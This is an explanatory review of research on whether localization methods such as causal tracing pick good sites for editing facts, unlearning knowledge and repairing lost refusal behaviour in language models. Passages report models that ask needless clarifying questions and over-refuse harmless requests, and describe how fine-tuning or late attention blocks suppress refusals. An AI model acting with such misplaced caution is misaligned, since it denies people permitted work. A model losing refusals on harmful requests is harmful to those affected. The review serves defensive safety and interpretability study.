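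The best layer also depends on what an engineer wants to preserve. Layer choice explained 27.9% of the variation in how well an edit carried over to paraphrases, but only 1.1% of the variation in how well it left similar subjects unchanged. Later layers generally did less damage to what else the model knew about the subject, according to a rough measure, which was mostly the reverse of the pattern for the other measures.

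Editing success was so close to the maximum that little variation was left for tracing to explain. Of the 5.3 points of variation that layer choice left over, tracing accounted for about 2%. But this can't be the only reason for the weak result, because the paraphrase scores left 72 points unexplained and tracing accounted for only 2.4 of them. The amount of variation explained also doesn't show whether stronger tracing effects go with better or worse edits. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbouring-subject scores, edits to facts with stronger tracing effects scored somewhat worse at most layers.

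Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because facts might otherwise be spread over the whole network, so that an edit anywhere would change part of them. For these 74 facts, tracing added 0.2 points. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset of questions, and with a form of ablation that set MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

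### Five versions of the editing problem

Replacing a true answer with a false one differs from tracing in several ways. Tracing uses a noisy prompt and measures the probability of the true answer. Hase and colleagues devised four more editing problems to test whether tracing results would match editing success better if the editing task were more like tracing. Their example is a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

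They used four editing methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five neighbouring layers with a limit on how much each weight could change. The table gives the range across the four methods.

| Problem | What the edit does | Variation explained by layer | Points added by tracing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Error injection | Raises "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Raises the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 0–1.5 |
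| Fact erasure | Lowers "Spain" | 64.3–92.5% | 0–0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Raises "Spain" | 38.3–90.5% | 0–1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Raises "Spain" while noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, mainly when the editing method was fine-tuning. Fact forcing is the only editing problem in which the edit has to work on the same noisy input as tracing. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to that input, because changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other problems. Even so, tracing accounted for only about 9% of the variation in editing success that layer choice left unexplained, and always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer for each fact. Fact forcing also has little practical use, because people don't need a model to answer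 correctly when noise obscures the subject.

Of the five editing tasks, fact amplification is closest to the engineer's, because it strengthens an answer that the model already tends to give. Fact erasure is closest to unlearning. Knowing where the fact is stored hardly helped with either task, though one would expect it to. Editing five layers, to match the five that tracing restores, made no difference.

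### How an edit can work where the fact isn't stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream is a running sum, so a new term can outweigh old ones without removing them. If three middle layers each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", an edit that makes another layer add 10 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, even though the three layers still contribute the same amount.

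In the interview, Hase said that when a fact seems to be stored at layer 10, editing often works at layer 5, 10 or 15. He called the explanation speculative, and it conflicts with evidence that the order of layers matters. He cited a study of BERT, an older language model, in which swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points and swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30. If later layers depend so much on the output of earlier ones, it is odd that new information can be added at such different depths.

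Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing can find where training happened to store a fact, but an editor can put the new fact in another of those layers.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more specific mechanism. An MLP block's activations for two subjects can differ in a direction that $W$ maps to zero, so the difference doesn't affect the block's output. A rank-one edit to $W$ can make that difference affect the output.

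For example, suppose a block's activations are $(1, 0)$ for the Space Needle and $(0, 1)$ for the Louvre, and that $W$ turns both into zero. The block then contributes nothing to either answer, and restoring its output does nothing. With $C$ equal to the identity matrix, ROME's formula gives

$$\hat{W}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = v_*, \qquad \hat{W}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = 0.$$

The edit changes the model's answer for the Space Needle's location to Paris and leaves its answer for the Louvre unchanged. This requires only that the block distinguish the two subjects, whether or not it stored their locations.

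Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL. They could often make the model complete a sentence with the wrong fact, such as putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome, by changing a single direction in an MLP block's activations. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that $W$ maps to zero. Copying the block's entire activation from the other prompt did almost nothing, which suggests that the block wasn't supplying the fact. They also showed that, over a wide range of middle layers, ROME's edits are roughly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. This makes it plausible that many successful edits create a new pathway instead of changing a stored fact.

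Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows which states carry a fact while the model answers, but they treat where to edit as a separate question. They credit tracing with showing the importance of the last token of the subject's name, which is also the best token for ROME to target on average. But they doubt that an edit at a located site confirms the location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* later tested this doubt with optimized edits at random sites.

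### Evidence from newer models

The experiments covered two models, the larger with six billion parameters, and short English prompts about simple relations. Hase and colleagues warn that larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. They also used few localization methods, all at the level of whole layers. They tuned the GPT-J editors on 100 facts at layer 6, so edits at other layers might have done better if tuned separately. That would make the ranking of layers less certain, but it would strengthen the finding that editing works at many layers.

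Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested the choice of layer more directly. They edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, then compared each fact's own best layer with the single layer that worked best overall. The single layer usually did nearly as well. In Llama-2-7B, on a set of factual questions, edits at the single layer were 96.7% accurate, compared with 96.9% for edits at each fact's best layer. So even a perfect method for locating individual facts would have improved accuracy very little there.

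The best fixed layer isn't necessarily the one that tracing picks. On a set of biographical facts in Gemma-3-12B, the best fixed layer reached 85.4%, a layer chosen by tracing reached 68.2%, and choosing the best layer for each fact reached 93.0%. Differences were usually smaller than this. Datta and colleagues chose layers using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's errors are to each layer's weights. In GPT-2 XL, those layers beat layers chosen by tracing by about 2% on an overall score. Tracing still did better than choosing at random, so it seems to be a rough guide to a good region of the network, even if it can't choose between layers for a particular fact.

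The best layer to edit depends on the model and the editor. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) reports that ROME and MEMIT worked best at layer 1, counting from zero, in Llama-3-8B, which has the same number of layers as the engineer's Llama-3.1-8B. Editors other than ROME can also work in the last layers. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma 3 computed by a trained network succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers and 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing.

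Tracing results for a single fact aren't very stable either. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which three prompts about the Eiffel Tower traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. An engineer who followed those results would edit a different layer depending on how the question was worded.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the tracing site but didn't match it exactly, so they chose layers by testing them, as some other researchers now do. *Moir* (2026) presents an editor that still uses causal tracing to choose layers in several models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

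### From a fact to a general behaviour

The override explanation also applies to refusal. In the toy model, for example, strengthening component A made up for the damage from C. A large patching effect at layer 10 of the engineer's Llama is therefore not enough reason to edit that layer.

The near-zero correlation doesn't carry over so directly to refusal. Hase and colleagues asked whether differences in tracing results between facts predict differences in editing success. A general repair to refusal is a single edit that has to work on average over many requests, so the relevant test compares each layer's average patching effect with the average success of repairs there. For facts, the averages agreed better than the individual results. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best near the tracing peak, and Datta and colleagues found that tracing did better than chance. A map of refusal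 could likewise lead an engineer to a reasonable region without identifying the best layer in it.

Refusal also lacks the convenient key that a fact has. A ROME edit can be keyed to the Space Needle's name, which is in the prompt from the first layer on. Harmful requests share no name or phrase, so a selective edit has to respond to the harm score, which is possible only at layers and tokens where the network has already represented the harm. An edit to a very early layer may therefore change facts well but be useless for refusal. The depth of the edit probably matters more for refusal than it did for most facts, though the engineer could still choose among the many layers where harm is readable.

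A general behaviour may also have no single location in the network. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances of the same rule had theirs in layers 13 to 15. If refusal is similar, tracing it with requests about bombs might identify different layers than tracing it with questions about whether the model should help with weapons.

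Finally, Hase and colleagues edited facts the model still knew, whereas the Alpaca model has lost refusals it once had. Further training can move even the tracing peak for facts. *Moir* reports that the peak in Qwen3-8B moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

To adapt the 2023 experiment to refusal, researchers would edit the damaged model at each layer in turn. They would also measure patching effects separately for fraud, weapons, hate speech and other categories of harm, and check whether the categories with the strongest effect at a layer regained the most refusals after a repair there.

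## Unlearning and steering: when localization helps

Unlearning means making a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. It should depend more on location than editing does, because information left intact at its source could still reach the answer by another route. In editing, the new fact only has to outweigh the old one, which helps explain why edits work at so many layers. Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely helped to choose a layer for erasing facts, but they measured only how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

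### Planting knowledge at a known site

In an ordinary model, nobody knows where training stored a piece of knowledge, so a localization method can't be checked against the true location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied refusal, solved this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing where the knowledge would be stored. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and two chat models, including the engineer's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

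They first trained each model on 90% of the questions, updating all its weights. They then picked 10% of the MLP neurons at random and taught the model the remaining questions by changing only those neurons' output vectors. They then made the model unlearn these remaining questions in two runs. One run changed only the neurons trained on them, and the other, as a control, changed only an equally large random set of different neurons.

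Lee and colleagues measured what remained after unlearning by using extraction strength. If the model needs the first $k$ of an answer's $n$ tokens before it can complete the rest, its extraction strength is $1 - k/n$, so needing 3 tokens out of 10 gives 0.7. Stronger unlearning usually also lowers extraction strength on questions the model should still answer. They therefore blended the weights from before and after unlearning in steps of 5% and plotted retention against forgetting for each blend. The area under this curve would be 1 for perfectly selective unlearning.

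| Unlearning method | Llama, true site | Llama, control | OLMo 2, true site | OLMo 2, control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower the answer's probability (WGA) | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Treat the answer as a bad example (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Prefer "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Scramble internal states (RMU) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

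The true site did better in four of the eight comparisons and the control in the other four, with no gap larger than 0.007. A second measure compared how much each model had forgotten by the point where it had lost 5% of its general usefulness, and it showed no reliable difference either. The smallest p-value on either measure was 0.31. A repeat with invented personal records gave 0.482 for the true site and 0.473 for the control.

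Most of these methods train on the final answer and don't specify how the weights should change, so they might have missed an advantage of the true site. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct target on Llama, training each layer's MLP output to match what it was before the model learned the extra questions. Changing the control neurons reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true ones.

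They also tested three published localization methods on models that had learned all the questions in the ordinary way. In Llama, unlearning scored 0.529 with randomly chosen neurons and 0.525 with the best localization method. In OLMo 2, the scores were 0.582 and 0.542. Poor localization alone could explain these results, but not the result of the planted experiment, where the researchers knew the site.

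This is strong evidence that unlearning doesn't require changing the exact neurons that learned the material. It is weaker evidence about which layers to change, such as layer 5 or layer 20. Both sets of neurons were scattered at random through the whole network, so the control always included neurons in the same layers as the true site. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether later training could bring the knowledge back.

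### Does hitting the true site make forgetting last?

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge in individual weights and tested whether it came back. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights eligible for planting. Text about a person could change only the weights given to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. The models later had to forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three.

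Researchers therefore know where the planted details are and can score an unlearning method by which weights it changes. The score is an AUROC, here the probability that a random planted weight ranks above a random other weight on some measure of change. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Boglioni and colleagues tried several measures of change and used the best score for each method.

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without choosing where to make changes. They also built OracleGrad, which receives the true list of weights and changes only those. The table shows the results for forgetting email addresses in the larger model.

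| Method | Answer tokens still correct | Change in MMLU score, points | Localization score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

None of the existing methods scored above 0.516 for any kind of detail in either model. But MemFlex suppressed the email addresses as completely as OracleGrad did, with the same loss of general knowledge, even though it changed the planted weights no more than the others. A method could therefore succeed on ordinary questions without locating the planted weights.

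The methods differed more after further training. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, then repeatedly asked them for the details that unlearning was meant to remove. The models leaked many email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. But SimNPO prevented leaks of phone numbers and driver's licences as well as OracleGrad did, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex.

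Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both training objective and site. The comparison lacks a matched control that applies OracleGrad's objective to the wrong weights. The six groups used 30% of the eligible weights, so a control could draw an equal number from the other 70%. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, which varied only the site, the apparent advantage of the true site disappeared, though that experiment didn't include further training.

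The planted weights formed no pattern, so a method that selects whole layers or modules had little chance of singling them out, which helps explain the low localization scores. Knowledge from ordinary training may be easier to find if it is concentrated in particular layers, or it may have no compact location, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge.

### Looking up a fact and extracting the answer

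The best evidence that location matters comes from comparing stages of a computation instead of sets of neurons. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B recall which sport an athlete plays. Early MLP blocks look up the fact by adding information about the sport to the vectors at the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLP blocks extract the answer by moving that information to the end of the prompt and turning it into a word.

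Standard tracing ranks components by their effect on the final output, so it can favour components that extract a fact over those that look it up. Many MLP blocks may each contribute a little to looking up an athlete's sport, while a few later components help produce the answer for every athlete. Disturbing one of those later components changes the output a lot. But if training disables that component, the sport is still present in the earlier vectors, and the model may retrieve it through other components when the question is worded differently.

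Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport. They chose roughly layers 2 to 8, where probe accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP blocks with the largest effect through those components. Both procedures look for where the information first appears rather than the components that most affect the output.

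They then fine-tuned only the chosen components. In one experiment, the model had to forget that basketball players play basketball while keeping its other knowledge. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport.

| Components trained | Ordinary prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
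| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching. Training the components it selected completely removed the answer from the model's responses to ordinary prompts, but the model still picked the right sport three quarters of the time when given four options. Testing only the original wording would have made this edit look perfect.

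Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so training all the MLPs or the whole network also left the model close to chance. In this experiment, most of the benefit of choosing the lookup layers came from avoiding the damage of a bad choice. The random components are a poor control because they were trained with a learning rate tuned for causal tracing, and training them barely removed the fact even from ordinary prompts.

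Lookup edits had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a new sport. On multiple-choice questions, the models chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after lookup edits than after edits to the other sites. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the original answers returned in models with lookup edits, compared with as much as 63% in models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing.

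The methods performed similarly on some tests. All the edits worked about equally well on the prompt format used in training. When the task was to reassign every player of one sport to golf, most sites gave similar results, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple choice. In the retraining test, edits to random components, to all MLPs and to the whole network were competitive with lookup edits. For the varied facts, retraining recovered almost nothing, regardless of the edit site. The 20% and 63% figures therefore show that lookup edits last longer than tracing-guided ones, but not that they last much longer than edits made without localization.

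The evidence that tracing fails because it favours extraction MLPs is also stronger for attribution patching than for causal tracing. For a set of 16 facts, attribution patching selected components containing 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, so it didn't favour extraction in that case.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who tested their models only with questions asked in the usual way. Guo and colleagues found little difference between sites on tests of that kind. Differences appeared when they changed the question format or trained the model further. The sites Guo and colleagues compared were also further apart, since lookup and extraction take place at different depths.

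For refusal, recognizing harm resembles looking up a fact, and producing a refusal resembles extracting it. The advice to edit the earlier stage doesn't carry over directly, because erasing a fact at its source removes it from every later route, whereas a repair has to make a route work again. In the Alpaca model, harm recognition is probably intact, so the earlier stage may need little repair. The testing method still applies, so besides testing whether the repair lasts, an engineer should count refusals on request formats that the repair didn't use.

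### Predicting success from the effect of a change

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts in one of two kinds of trainable weights, one of which was a LoRA adapter. A localization score identified where each fact was stored with an AUROC of 0.981, but the storage site was the better place to unlearn the fact for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would predict. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36, so always choosing it would have worked much better than following the localization score. Fixed choices did similarly well in Datta and colleagues' tests on facts.

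Qian and colleagues propose ranking groups of weights by what the planned update would do to them. They compute the update once, without applying it, and estimate its effect if only group $g$ could change. The calculation is like the fast screen for weight patching, but uses the planned update and its effect on the relevant loss. The score is

$$s(g) = \frac{F_g - \max(R_g, P_g, 0)}{|N_g| + \epsilon},$$

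where $F_g$ is the predicted gain in forgetting, $R_g$ and $P_g$ are the predicted damage to retained knowledge and other protected behaviour, $N_g$ is the predicted effect on neutral text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A group scores well if changing it should cause forgetting without doing much else.

The best weights to change depend on the training objective. NPO and SimNPO are closely related objectives, but the sets of weights selected for them, which were the same size, shared only about a quarter of their weights, so both sets couldn't have come from a single map of where the knowledge is stored.

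The full method also rechecks its selection near the end of training. In one set of experiments, it swapped 1% of the selected groups for others after 160 of 200 steps, then trained with both the original and changed selections for 20 more steps. If the swap helped enough, the method compared five selections by training each to the end. On LACUNA, it achieved a better average balance of forgetting and damage than the chosen baselines in all six comparisons using NPO or SimNPO. With a third objective, several simpler selections did better. The late check usually added little, with a median gain of 0.0025 in the main test of the third objective.

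Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested small trials more directly, but by steering the model instead of editing its weights. They used 3,000 records built from questions in nine public datasets. For each record, they computed directions $v$ that separated statements of the correct answer from statements of a wrong one. They then added a multiple of a direction to the residual stream at one layer,

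$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and measured the change in the margin between the two answers, $\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$. In one chemistry record, the answers were 72.0 and 56.6 seconds. The researchers also checked related questions about the same experiment and unrelated ones, such as which of Newton's laws a sentence described. An intervention was useful if it moved the target margin without damaging the others, with thresholds set by the effects of random directions.

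The aim was to predict what would happen at strengths 0.25 and 0.5. One set of predictors described the localization, including how well the direction separated the two kinds of statement. Another set recorded the model's response to a trial at strength 0.1. The table shows AUROC averaged over eight outcomes, such as moving the target or damaging a related answer, for a shared subset of 500 records.

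| Model | Basic information | Plus localization | Plus small trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.612 | 0.611 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.621 | 0.634 | 0.805 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.801 |

Localization raised AUROC by between 0 and 0.022, while the small trial raised it by between 0.164 and 0.217. The researchers ran the full set of 3,000 records only on Qwen3-1.7B, and the result was similar. AUROC rose from 0.686 to 0.688 with localization and to 0.849 with the trial.

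The localized directions often had little effect. In the full study, the best of them moved the target past the threshold for 13.1% of records, compared with 9.5% for a random direction. Finding better directions might not have made localization more predictive. In Qwen3.5-2B, the best directions worked for 32.0% of records, compared with 8.6% for random ones, but localization still added only 0.013 to the prediction.

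As expected, a weak intervention predicts the effect of a stronger one along the same direction and on the same prompts. Usefully, the weak trial also revealed likely side effects. In a test on 100 new records, Jing and colleagues used two weak trials to choose a strength or to leave the model alone. Compared with always using one fixed strength, this reduced damage to related answers from 6.0% to 1.8% when suppressing an answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when strengthening one. The method needed fewer than three evaluations per case, compared with 26 to try every strength, and left the model alone in about four cases out of ten.

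These are changes in the relative probability of two fixed answers. When the models wrote freely, steering sometimes changed the text but didn't reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. The trial results also transferred only weakly to ROME edits, so a steering trial isn't a dependable guide to where a lasting edit will work.

### Decisions that respond to steering but resist editing

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found the same gap between steering and editing in a behaviour closer to refusal. They gave language models a short instruction, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace with three items. The model had to act on the right item or, if the instruction was ambiguous, ask a question. Many models asked even when only one item fitted. Like over-refusal, this is misplaced caution, and the repair has to remove it without removing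 the justified questions.

Five of the 13 model families considered were suitable for the study. In each one, a direction separated episodes in which the model asked needlessly from those in which it acted. Changing the state's coordinate along this direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions on held-out episodes. Changes along random directions almost never did.

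Those percentages come from pushing the coordinate well beyond its usual value for an action. Setting it to the usual value changed only 12% to 20% of decisions in four model families, but 75% in Phi-4. The tests of random directions used only this milder setting, where the gap between the located direction and the controls is smaller but still clear.

The researchers then tried to make the correction permanent with LoRA adapters trained on corrected episodes. One adapter could change only the band of layers around the located site, and the other could change every layer. To pass, an edit had to halve both the number of interventions by a simulated supervisor and the overall burden of supervision, while losing few justified questions and little general ability. They repeated the whole procedure three times for every model except Gemma.

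| Model | Needless questions removed by steering | Located band, edits that passed | All layers, edits that passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Steering worked in all five families, but the edit confined to the located band passed consistently only in Qwen. Localization helped there because editing all layers removed too many justified questions every time. In Gemma and Mistral-Nemo, the localized edit removed too many. Gemma stopped asking questions altogether, even when the instruction was ambiguous.

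Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models a localized edit would work on. They first proposed that it would work when the decision direction was nearly perpendicular to a direction for the general style of asking. Later they proposed that it would work when the located site was deep in the network. They recorded each rule's predictions before seeing the results. Both rules failed on new models, and they decided not to fit a third to the same data.

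A test of different band widths suggests that the localized edit failed in Gemma because it covered too few layers. With three layers, the adapter couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned them as a blanket rule never to ask for clarification. It learned to act on clear instructions and still ask about ambiguous ones only with 18 of the 26 layers. In Qwen, 8 of the 36 layers were enough. A repair to refusal could fail in the same way if a narrow set of weights can learn to refuse but not to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

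The study compared the located band with the whole network but not with an equally wide band elsewhere, so it can't show whether Qwen benefited from an edit at the right place or just from a smaller edit. That control would be easy to add, since it needs only the same adapter on different layers.

### Small trial edits as a guide to repair

The engineer's natural next step is to test edits instead of steering interventions, in a shortened version of the edit sweep. Training each of the Alpaca model's 32 layers separately for 20 steps would take 640 steps, while a full 200-step repair at each layer would take 6,400. Qian and colleagues' score could shorten the list further if the engineer replaced its terms for forgetting and damage with terms for restored refusal and new over-refusal.

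The early ranking might not last, because a site that improves quickly could later level off or start causing over-refusal. To check whether the trials predicted the final results, the engineer should complete the repair at several sites, including some that did poorly in the trial and some wider bands of layers.

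## Repairs to refusal tried at several sites

Researchers have rarely compared repairs to refusal at different places in the same model. Kompella and Mahajan did so in Sarvam-30B, which refuses harmful requests less reliably in Indian languages than in English. They traced how the model gets from a harmful request to a refusal, changed the model at several points along that path, and measured how many refusals each change recovered and how much it damaged fluency.

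The experiment used 100 harmful requests, each with a closely matched harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Recovery is the share of harmful requests that the original model answered but the changed model clearly refuses. Sarvam-30B writes a chain of thought before its answer.

### A harm signal that the languages share

A probe trained to identify the language of a prompt was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the middle layers drop much of the information about language. They also represent harm similarly in every language. At layer 11, the harm directions for any two Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and those for English and an Indian language about 0.90.

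Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model's weaker refusals in Indian languages don't come from a failure to detect harm. That is mostly fair, but the harm signal was stronger in English. The average states for harmful and harmless prompts were 37.4 units apart in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and the English harm probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate. A weaker signal along the same direction could still explain part of the gap in refusals.

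The harm signal alone predicted refusals poorly. Along the harm direction, refused and answered prompts were never more than about one standard deviation apart. The full difference between them was almost at right angles to that direction, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan take this as a sign that the model forms its refusals in its later layers.

The growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth and are unusually long at layer 18 of this model. The 90-degree angle between the harm and refusal directions may also depend partly on which tokens they compared. They measured harm at the request and refusal where the model gives its verdict, and in GPT-OSS-20B the angle depended heavily on the choice of tokens.

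Steering gives better evidence. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass made a refusal word more likely in the prediction read off at that layer, but the effect faded in later layers and was gone by the output. Adding it again for every token the model wrote recovered 65% of the missed refusals (95% interval 50% to 78%), compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length. With the harm direction added at every token, the model refused 4% of harmless prompts.

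Kompella and Mahajan infer that refusal develops in this model as it generates text. A small push could, for example, change a few words in the chain of thought, which then become input for the rest of the output.

They also steered at other layers:

| Layer steered | Missed refusals recovered |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

The result for layer 10 is 15 points higher than in the main trial, so small differences between layers may not mean much. But the drop after layer 10 is too large to dismiss. An engineer who chose layer 11, because the languages share the harm signal there, would therefore be steering where the effect starts to weaken. Layer 8 may not be the best choice either, because Kompella and Mahajan report the refusal rate on harmless requests only for layer 10.

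Steering along the refusal direction, computed from refused and answered responses at the verdict, produced at most one refusal in five attempts.

### Late experts push for refusal, late attention against it

To find out what writes the refusal, Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each block raised or lowered the score of a refusal word. One method reads each block's direct contribution to the final sum. The other also counts effects that pass through later layers, by multiplying a block's output $a_c$ by the sensitivity of the score $F$ to that output:

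$$A_c = a_c \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_c}.$$

By this second estimate, the experts in the last layer contributed +9.5 and that layer's attention block contributed −8.9. All other layers contributed close to zero. The direct method gave the same signs for these two blocks but also found contributions from experts in layers 14 to 17.

If the score responds in proportion, doubling the experts' output should raise it by 9.5, and halving the attention block's output by only 4.45. An engineer relying on this estimate would therefore amplify the experts.

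### The price of each repair

The table shows Kompella and Mahajan's results for both changes and several others. Cost is the changed model's perplexity on ordinary text divided by the original model's perplexity of about 15. A cost of 1.09 means a perplexity of about 16, and 2.16 means about 32.

| Change | Missed refusals recovered | Perplexity relative to original |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halve last-layer attention | 54% | 1.09 |
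| Cut last-layer attention to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double last-layer experts | 50%, on six prompts | 2.16 |
| Triple the last layer's shared expert | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight attributed heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Remove four attributed heads | 0% | 0.94 |
| Steer along the harm direction at layer 10 | 65% | Not measured |

Halving the attention block's output was the best of the changes whose side effects were measured, and it caused a refusal on only one of 35 harmless prompts. It would also be easy to make permanent, since halving the block's output weights has the same effect. Cutting the output to a quarter recovered fewer refusals and had much worse side effects, so the block evidently does more than oppose refusal.

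Doubling the experts reduced fluency far more and produced degraded text instead of clean refusals. Three successes in six prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 80%. Tripling the shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing, reduced the output to repeated formatting markers. Kompella and Mahajan think amplification pushes late activations outside their normal range, whereas weakening attention releases a behavior the model already has.

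The researchers edited the individual heads that seemed most responsible for the opposition. The edits left fluency intact, but the model refused no more often than the 3% counted without any edit. The opposition may come from many heads together. But most outputs hit the length limit before the model reached a verdict, whereas the test of halved attention let the model finish, so the test of the head edits may have stopped too early to show that they worked.

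The other comparisons also have limits. Kompella and Mahajan measured recovery on different sets of prompts, so the rates of 65% for steering and 54% for halving attention don't show which works better. They used a language model to label refusals, with little human checking. They measured perplexity on English Wikipedia text, which could miss damage to the model's performance in Tamil or Bengali, the kind of languages the repair is for. Their table also has no matched control, such as halving attention in a layer with little measured effect on refusal.

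A repair to individual late experts might also work in one language and fail in another. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts whose use best tracked harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. At layer 18, the overlap was two at most. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this lower overlap may cause the uneven refusals, though they didn't test it by changing the routing.

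### The same method in a second model

Kompella and Mahajan repeated the attribution in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model that also uses experts. The model complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. Again, a late block of experts increased refusal (+10.2, at layer 47) and an attention block reduced it by the same amount (−10.2, at layer 40). The direct method had shown almost no contribution from attention, so an engineer using that method alone would have missed the attention block's effect.

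Weakening the opposing attention again did less damage than amplifying the experts, leaving perplexity unchanged while amplification raised it by 20%. But Kompella and Mahajan don't report how many refusals the weaker attention recovered, so only its advantage in perplexity clearly transferred. Amplifying experts across a band of layers raised refusals by 24 percentage points to 59%, and amplifying them further made the output incoherent.

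They attribute the limited effect to architecture, since Qwen lacks the shared expert that they describe as changing Sarvam's behaviour with little side damage. That description is hard to reconcile with their own table of side effects, in which tripling Sarvam's shared expert recovered nothing and raised perplexity nearly 24-fold. Qwen also answered without a chain of thought, so the experiment couldn't test whether refusal builds up during writing in other models.

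### Restoring one direction after different kinds of damage

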